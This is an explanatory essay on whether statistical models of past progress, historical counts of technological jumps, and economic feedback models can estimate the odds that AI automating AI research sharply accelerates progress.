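# Can Past Volatility Price an Acceleration Caused by AI Automating AI Research?

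## The question and the ideas it rests on

Measures of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to improve along fairly regular trends, which forecasters extend to judge how capable future systems will be. Much of the worry about the next few years concerns a break from these trends. Progress could speed up sharply if AI systems come to do most of the research needed to build better ones. Forecasters disagree about how to estimate the odds of such a speedup, particularly whether the ups and downs of past progress help predict it.

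Suppose two forecasters want to estimate the odds that next year will bring two ordinary years' worth of progress (the numbers here are invented). The first looks up a capability score and finds that it has risen by an average of 10 points a year, with about two years in three landing within 4 points of that average. A 20-point gain would be two and a half standard deviations above the average, and if yearly gains follow a bell curve, a gain at least that large happens about six times in a thousand. The second forecaster agrees with the calculation but rejects the estimate, because people did the research in every year on record. If AI systems start doing it, the second forecaster argues, next year's gain will come from a different process, and past variation is irrelevant to how large it might be.

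A real exchange on the forum LessWrong was similar to this one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task AI can complete. In the thread *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton argued that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a curve that steepens faster than an exponential based on these measurements alone. A forecaster whose published model included such a curve replied that the two of them mostly agreed about the data. The forecaster had included the curve for conceptual reasons, and said the measurements so far did little to distinguish it from a plain exponential. Both were setting aside the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Including that possibility widens the gap between arguing from the data and arguing from the mechanism.

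### Putting a price on the event

The phrase about two years in one comes from the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and an earlier version described such AI as able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling progress in overall capabilities or doubling what researchers get done. Anthropic (2026) settled on overall capabilities in its log of changes to the policy.

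The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is stricter still. To meet its threshold, progress must run at double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Research automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The company counts the threshold as met if it *observes or expects* such a doubling, so applying it requires a forecast, and heavier security and monitoring depend on the result.

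To price an event here means to put a probability on it that could guide a bet or a policy, whether or not a market exists. Someone who puts the odds at 5% should pay up to five cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A government with the same odds should spend a million dollars on a precaution that would avert a hundred-million-dollar loss, since the precaution is worth buying at any probability above 1%. A single best guess about next year's progress isn't enough to make either decision. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of cost trends in dozens of technologies, argues that good plans need the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and that a point forecast can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take the forecast too seriously.

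Anyone pricing an event must first define it, and an acceleration in AI progress is fiddly to define. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave probabilities for a threefold acceleration. The survey asked whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring at least as large a relative increase in *effective compute* as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines bigger training runs with better methods. If a later model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. It is hard to say when two very different models have "the same performance",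 so METR used an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

### Trend, drift and volatility

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. This growth forms a curve on an ordinary graph and a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 200 to 400. With natural logarithms, which forecasters mostly use, every doubling adds about 0.69.

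Doubling the rate of progress therefore squares the yearly gain. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In natural logarithms, the ordinary year's gain is 2.2 and the doubled year's is 4.4. An 18-fold gain, which "twice as much" might suggest, is only 2.9.

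The *trend* is the straight line or other smooth path that the series follows once the yearly noise is averaged out, and the *drift* is the average amount the measure improves per year. Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor costs, with a drift of 0.50 on the logarithmic scale, which means the cost fell by about 39% per year on average.

*Volatility* is the typical size of the yearly departures from the drift. For transistors it was 0.24, so a fairly ordinary year could bring a drop of anywhere from 23% to 52%. DRAM memory chips had nearly the same drift, 0.45, but a volatility of 0.38, so their ordinary range was 7% to 56%. An investor who knew only the two drifts would miss that DRAM was less predictable.

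A *shock* is the departure from the drift in a single year. If transistor costs fall by 0.70 in a year when the drift is 0.50, the shock is 0.20 in the direction of faster progress. The forecast for the following year depends on the model. A forecaster who fits a fixed line through the data treats the shock as temporary and expects a drop of only 0.30, which would return the series to the line. In a *random walk with drift*, the model Farmer and Lafond use, the shock is permanent. The next expected drop is 0.50 again, starting from the new, lower cost, and successive shocks accumulate.

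The second forecaster disputes the assumption of *stationarity*. In a stationary noise model, the drift and the volatility stay fixed, so every yearly change is drawn from the same distribution, though the series itself can keep rising or falling. With the transistor figures, a year of double progress is a change of 1.00, which is about two volatilities above the drift. Under stationarity, that change is exactly as unusual in the last decade of the record as in the first. If the drift itself rises to 1.00, however, the same change becomes average. Statisticians call a period in which the drift and the volatility stay fixed a *regime*, and the date at which either changes a *structural break*.

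### Jumps, faster rates and feedback

"A sudden acceleration" can refer to at least three different things. A *level jump* is a one-off gain after which progress resumes at the old rate. A *growth-rate change* is a lasting change in the drift, with or without a jump. *Feedback acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up because better AI does more of the research that improves AI. Here is each of them in an invented index that had been gaining 10 points a year:

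| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Growth-rate change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Feedback acceleration | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 170 | 210 |

Every row shows double progress in year 3, and the rows can't be told apart by the numbers up to that point. A random walk can represent the level jump as one very large shock, but it can't naturally represent the other two cases if its drift stays fixed.

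Forethought's research note *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) separates some of the same quantities in the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress. Two of them are how long the handover takes and the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster the first stretch of AI-driven progress is than the last stretch of human-driven progress. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that is a separate question, even if the initial speed-up is large.

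### What the series measure

AI progress has no natural unit like dollars per transistor, so the choice of data series matters more than it does for hardware. Three kinds of series come up often.

Benchmark indices are the first kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and any single one has a short useful life, since weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the statistics from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and the expected score is

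$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI share a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. So a model needs about 35 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. The fit uses only benchmark results, not release dates or computing budgets. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

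Those anchors are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that an ECI value means nothing by itself. Differences between values are meaningful because the scale is supposed to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is as impressive at 140 as at 100. Drift in the ECI is therefore measured in points per year, with no further logarithm to take, and a steeper slope means faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, presents the method partly as a way to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, relies on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

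METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 50% and 80% horizons are both read off this curve, and that the 80% horizon is always much shorter. A horizon that goes from one hour to two and then to four is growing exponentially, so analysts usually take its logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this to put progress on an approximately linear scale.

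Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends on the choice of vertical axis. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a steady gain of 10 points a year means the horizon quadruples every year, so the same progress is a straight line on one chart and an explosive curve on the other. Anyone who says that progress has doubled has therefore chosen an axis, perhaps without noticing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the two graphs as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and expresses doubt that either really measures AI capability.

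*Pretraining loss* is a more basic quantity. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly they do this on text they have not seen, so lower is better. Suppose a model typically gives a probability of one in eight to the word that comes next. Its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. If training raises that probability to one in seven, the loss falls to 1.95. Researchers also report perplexity, which is 8 and 7 in these two cases. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

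Loss is precise and does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions, but it covers only the first stage of training. METR points out that perplexity misses gains from later stages, such as the training that produces "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* adds that nobody has a clear account of how loss or benchmark scores relate to general intelligence.

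### AI research and what automating it would mean

Much of AI research repeats the same steps. Researchers think of a change, such as a new way for a model to store what it has read, write the code, train small models with and without the change, and compare them. Most ideas fail at this point. The ones that work go into a large training run, where they may not work as well as they did in the small models. The inputs are therefore ideas, code, experiments and computing power, and the experiments need computing power in addition to what the final run uses.

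Anthropic has sometimes called the successful ideas "compute multipliers". In Cotra's account, effective compute is the product of these multipliers and the computing power used in training. Researchers therefore influence only part of the total, and they need more than their own labour to find the next multiplier. *Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done. The *pace multiplier* is the factor by which overall AI progress runs faster than in some stated earlier period. A company could therefore double its labour uplift and see much less than a doubling of its pace multiplier.

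Automating research would mean AI systems doing these steps in place of people. Under Anthropic's policy, research is fully automated if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Automation can also be partial, to many degrees, and better AI can feed back into research in more than one way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two. More capable systems can take over a larger share of the research tasks, and more efficient systems get more done per unit of computing power on the tasks they already have. Tadepalli reserves the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration in which both computing power and human labour stay fixed, so that no outside input can be the cause.

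The feedback loop could also run through hardware. Forethought describes two such loops, one in chip technology, where AI designs better chips, and one in chip production, where AI and robots build more of them. Chip factories take years to build, so people who speak of a sudden acceleration nearly always mean the software loop.

None of these loops needs to begin on a particular day. Forethought dates the handover by comparing how much progress would speed up with 1% more AI workers and with 1% more human workers. The handover begins when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect and ends when it exceeds nine tenths, though Forethought admits that both cut-offs are arbitrary. Under such a definition, the second forecaster's "different process" can arrive gradually, and the latest years of a series may already contain some of it.

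## How a fitted noise model puts odds on a jump

The first forecaster arrived at six in a thousand by treating the drift and the volatility as known. In practice a forecaster has to estimate both from the record, and a short record gives poor estimates. Farmer and Lafond worked out how much wider this makes the range of likely outcomes, then checked their formula against the cost histories of 53 technologies.

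### From past gains to odds

Take an invented measure, already on a suitable scale, that gained 0.95, 1.4, 0.75, 1.05, 0.6 and 1.25 units in its last six years. In a random walk with drift, its level in year *t* is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where μ is the drift and *n* is that year's shock, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *K*, the volatility. The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the six changes, which is 1 unit a year. Only the first and last levels affect this average, because everything in between cancels out. The standard deviation of the changes around their average, 0.3, is the estimate of the volatility.

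If the true drift were 1 unit and the true standard deviation 0.3, a gain of 2 units next year would be 3.33 standard deviations above the drift. The chance of a gain at least that large would be about 0.04%, or one in 2,300.

But six changes can't pin down either value. The average has a standard error of 0.12, so the true drift could easily be 0.9 or 1.1. For a forecast τ years ahead based on *m* past changes, the variance of the forecast error is

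$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from the future shocks, one per year. The second, *K*²/*m*, comes from the error in the estimated drift, which is repeated every year of the forecast. With six past changes, the drift error adds a sixth to the variance of a one-year forecast, doubles the variance at six years and triples it at twelve. In the example, the drift error raises the chance of a 2-unit year from 0.04% to 0.1%.

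The error in the volatility matters much more. Six changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 are compatible with a true volatility anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.74 (a 95% interval). If it were 0.6, a 2-unit year would have a chance of about 5%. To allow for this error, Farmer and Lafond replace the bell curve with *Student's t distribution*, which has thicker tails, especially when the record is short. They divide the forecast error by the estimated volatility times √(τ + τ²/*m*), and the result follows a t distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 2-unit year, dividing the extra unit this way gives 3.09. With five degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding that is about 1.4%, or one in 74.

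Accounting for the shortness of a six-year record raises the odds about thirtyfold, from 0.04% to 1.4%. The government that could spend a million dollars to avert a hundred-million-dollar loss should refuse at 0.04% and pay at 1.4%. A record of twenty changes with the same average and spread would have given odds of about 0.2%.

The odds of a year with twice the usual progress also depend heavily on the ratio of volatility to drift, which is unusually low in the invented series. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, with volatility rising by about 0.08 for every 0.10 of extra yearly improvement. For a fast-improving technology on their fitted line, a doubled year is little more than one standard deviation above the drift and should happen about one year in ten. Solar modules had a drift of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so a doubled year should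 happen one year in four.

So far the shocks have been independent, but a good year may tend to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock carry over:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

Here *v* is a fresh random shock each year, and θ is the fraction of it that carries over to the next. Some carry-over can arise simply because a yearly figure is often an average over the year, and averaging a random walk this way makes successive changes correlated. At the chosen value of θ, 0.63, carry-over barely changes the odds for a single year, but it has a larger effect over longer runs. The chance of gaining 6 units in three years, when the drift implies 3, rises from about 0.3% to about 0.6%. These figures are rough because the formula with carry-over is only approximate for a record this short.

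### What the hindcasts tested

A hindcast is a forecast made as if from some past date, with the later data hidden. Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts from every year they could in each technology's record, estimating the drift and volatility from the five changes up to that year and forecasting up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They rescaled each error by the size the formula predicted so that they could pool errors from different technologies, such as transistors and polystyrene, and compare them all with the t distribution.

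The forecasts overlap, so their errors aren't independent and ordinary significance tests would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated datasets that obeyed their model exactly and hindcast them in the same way, which showed how much the results could vary by chance alone.

The version with independent shocks failed because actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones across the twenty horizons, and the pooled errors fitted the t distribution about as well as the simulated ones did. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so this agreement is partly built in. Still, one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once. Averaging the θ estimates for individual technologies instead gave 0.25, which the test rejected. I can't confidently attribute the gap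 between 0.25 and 0.63 to a single cause, but some of the carry-over may be compensating for other faults in the model.

A later test went less well. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, against actual costs in 2019. Statistical models of this kind beat panels of experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

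A forecast based only on the calendar leaves out whatever actually lowers costs. The main alternative is the *experience curve*, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 technologies using both methods. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production.

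Forecasts based on cumulative production resemble those based on a time trend because production mostly grew exponentially. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years and looks much like a steady time trend. For solar modules, the two methods implied yearly cost declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213 on the logarithmic scale. If production had suddenly tripled, the forecasts would have diverged. Lafond and colleagues stress that this difference matters for policy if production really does cause costs to fall. A time trend can have an excellent forecasting record simply because whatever drives progress has kept growing at its usual pace.

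The 1.4% in the example rests on three assumptions, and the hindcasts tested them unevenly.

The first assumption is that the drift and volatility stay fixed. If they changed over time, forecasts based on old data would be misleading, and a longer record might not help. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from four changes to sixteen, the errors shrank roughly as they should if the parameters were constant. Their data include some clear structural breaks, and the pooled results include the resulting errors. They conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to ruin the forecasts. That is good evidence about the average technology, but a forecaster with a specific reason to expect a break must add the chance of a new regime separately.

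The second assumption is that shocks in every technology follow the same kind of distribution, differing only in drift and volatility. The hindcasts support this for most of the errors but provide much less evidence about the far tail, because the number of independent forecasts is well below 6,391 and an event with a one-in-2,300 chance might not appear among them.

The hindcasts could not test the third assumption, that the technologies in the sample are a fair guide to the one being forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records. One of those was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which to drop. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random made little difference to the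 results, but this can't correct a bias that all of them share. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their closely related dataset, which came from published studies of experience curves.

### Counting past jumps

Another way to estimate the odds of a jump, without a noise model, is to count how often jumps have happened. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured their size in years of progress at the previous rate.

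AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 with a new invention. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump puts the measure 95 years ahead of the old trend. The researchers called a jump substantial at 10 years and large at 100. They called it robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from a well-established trend, since a departure from a messy trend is not very surprising.

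They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic:

| | All jumps of 10+ years | Jumps of 100+ years | Robust jumps of 10+ years | Robust jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column, because one event can affect several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first intercontinental missile is another. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump, even though aeroplanes still held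 the record for carrying weapons across the Atlantic.

The size of a jump depends on the curve the researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as it seems to have done in the naval data. The researchers normally assumed a straight line or an exponential. They also waited for a third point before accepting that a trend had sped up, so they could count the start of a lasting speedup as a jump.

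On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a robust jump of 100 years or more. Pooling all the years gives a rate of around 0.02%, but that rate is weighted heavily toward thousands of ancient years with poor data. Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, a large share for such rare events.

AI Impacts describes its counts as a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, starts from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list to avoid this problem. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had shown a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of these would count as large and robust under stricter scrutiny. Combining these figures with a rough 1% chance per year for technologies that jump at all again gives about 0.1% a year. The agreement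 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author relied mostly on quick reading and personal judgement. The author also concedes that such rates might apply only while humans do the research.

An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), concluded that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress are rare on measures people care about. It excludes cases where a measure rises from zero, because otherwise the first scooter ever built would count as an infinitely large jump. It also concludes that the arguments for treating AI as an exception are unconvincing. After the full count, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though "still not that common". Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump worth even ten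 years of progress.

These counts can't give the odds of the event in the worked example, because two years of progress in one year is a jump of one year, far below the ten-year cut-off. A technology could double its pace for several years without entering the table, as long as no single data point was far enough ahead of the old trend.

The odds of much bigger jumps depend on whether the noise has *fat tails*, meaning that extreme shocks are far more common than under a bell curve with the same volatility. Unlike the thick tails of the t distribution in the worked example, which came from uncertainty about the volatility, fat tails in the shocks themselves would not thin out as the record grew. If the true drift and volatility were 1 and 0.3, but the shocks followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of a 2-unit year would be about 0.5% instead of 0.04%. Farmer and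 Lafond found little evidence of fat tails, and their simulations showed that such tails mostly enlarge errors at short horizons. But their model did worst at short horizons, with actual errors at one and two years visibly larger than predicted, though still within the range that luck could explain. The historical counts give more reason for concern. In the worked example, even with the allowance for a short record, a ten-year jump has a chance of about one in three million per year, while AI Impacts found robust jumps ten times that size at a rate of about one in a thousand. The comparison is biased against the noise model, since the researchers sought out jumpy trends, and a century of progress can be a small amount in a trend that was barely moving. Still, if the shocks followed a bell curve, selection would have to account for an enormous gap. Grace lists the full distribution of step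 sizes, including small ones, as a question for further research. Without it, a forecaster has no tested way to estimate the odds of a very large jump from the ordinary ups and downs of a series.

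## How automated research would feed back into progress

In a noise model, the forecaster estimates the drift from the historical record. To work out what would happen if AI systems did the research instead of people, the second forecaster needs to know what produces the drift. Most attempts to do this adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy model of this feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI system does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only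 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of AI systems.

### The feedback equation

Let *S* stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a fixed stock of chips can achieve with it, and let *R* stand for research effort. With suitable units,

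$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ discounts parallel work. If it is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 74% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *S*, which gives the growth rate:

$$g = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}.$$

If β is 1, the same team achieves half the percentage growth once the software is twice as good.

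Now suppose that human research effort grows at a steady rate *n*. If software gets too far ahead of research effort, the denominator drags growth down, and if software falls behind, growth picks up. Growth therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate:

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, n.$$

This is steady exponential progress, and the drift stays fixed as long as research effort keeps growing at its usual pace. The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort* and written *r*.

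Once AI systems do all the research, better software lets the same chips run more researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S* raised to the power λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β, which is the same as *r* exceeding 1. If λ equals β, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next four take about 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 42 months, by which time the software is 100,000 times better. At 46 months the equation gives infinite quality, which is called a finite-time singularity. The model must stop applying before then.

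### Estimates of the returns

Because *r* also governs human research, researchers can estimate it before any automation by counting how many times software doubled when cumulative research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson collect central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson guess a range of 1 to 4 after allowing for new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and may have depended on that growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that the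 software loop would accelerate by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4. Growing computing power probably biases the estimates upward, while leaving out the later stages of training biases them downward.

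A λ of 1.40 is also odd, as is the 1.2 in the worked example. In Jones's model λ can't exceed 1, because it is a discount for duplicated work, but a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Part of the explanation may be that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate attributes its contribution to them. The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does also depends on λ. Halving both exponents leaves *r* unchanged, yet the tenfold speedup then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

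### Computing power for experiments

So far, research effort has meant labour alone. The simplest way to add computing power is the *Cobb-Douglas* form:

$$R = L^{a} E^{1-a}.$$

Here *L* is labour, *E* is computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight on labour. With equal weights and a fixed *E*, four times the labour gives only twice the research effort. The condition for acceleration tightens from λ > β to *a*λ > β. In the worked example, each doubling would then take 1.32 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times, so progress would slow rather than accelerate.

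Even so, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power in a Cobb-Douglas model. That may be too generous, since a thousand brilliant researchers with one chip between them would mostly be waiting for it. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas form and 0 if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Here is what extra labour would do to research effort at two elasticities, with equal weights and the computing power held fixed:

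| Labour multiplied by | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Research effort, elasticity of 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can at most double research effort. The two rows barely differ while the labour uplift is small, so it would be hard to tell from the early effects of automation which row is right.

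Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, meaning each can replace the other fairly well. When they allowed for the growing scale of the most advanced models, the two were complements, meaning each replaces the other poorly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

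The disagreement is over how large experiments must be. Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by saying that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This holds if experiments stay the same size. If researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the newest models, the growth in experiment size cancels the savings. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion in that case.

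Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, predicting how a familiar method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one will. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but fairly small gains when it is low, so a small test would have understated its benefits.

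### Work that only people can do

While automation is partial, the remaining human work can limit the pace of the whole. Suppose research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, people can concentrate on the other 10%, and research runs at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Acceleration therefore depends on how quickly the human-only share keeps shrinking.

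Tadepalli calls this rate μ, meaning that a 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions and there is plenty of AI labour for everything else, research effort grows in proportion to *S* to the power μ, so acceleration requires μλ > β. In the worked example, μ would have to exceed 0.83, so each doubling of software quality must remove at least 44% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli lets tasks partly substitute for one another, which makes the requirement less strict.

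Partial automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at the work AI does less to improve. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs.

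### Training time and physical limits

In the feedback equation, every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought, although developers can make smaller improvements to a finished model more quickly. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a bigger model.

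In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how far this feedback can go. He calls the time needed for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many trips can finish before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so there can be no finite-time singularity, however large the gains per trip become. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.

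Suppose each trip around the feedback loop doubles software quality. At three months per trip, software improves 16-fold in a year. If trips shorten to one month but no further, growth speeds up until software improves 4,096-fold in a year, and then holds at that rate. Ord finds a path like this plausible, in which software improves at a slow exponential rate under human research, speeds up as machines take over, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually plateaus. The gains per trip could also grow, in which case progress would keep accelerating without reaching a singularity. A fast exponential could still be dangerous, because research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

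The plateau comes from physical limits. Forethought guesses in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient, with very wide uncertainty, but the paper includes a scenario in which the explosion slows after about three. In the worked example, software must improve by five orders of magnitude for the pace to rise tenfold. A limit at three would therefore stop the acceleration at roughly four times the starting pace, or sooner, because returns would fall near the limit.

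### Loops through chips and money

Better AI can also lead to better chips, or to more revenue to buy them. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models such combinations as a network, and Cunningham and colleagues set out the paper's condition for acceleration. For each pair of things that accumulate, such as software and computing power, a matrix records how much faster the first accumulates if there is 1% more of the second. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

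Suppose, for example, that 1% more software makes software accumulate 0.8% faster and chips 0.4% faster, and 1% more chips does the same with the roles reversed. Neither loop is strong enough to accelerate progress alone, since 0.8 is below 1. But 1% more of both makes each accumulate 1.2% faster, which is more than the 1% needed to keep their growth rates steady, so progress accelerates. The eigenvalue is 1.2. For software alone, the matrix is the single number 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

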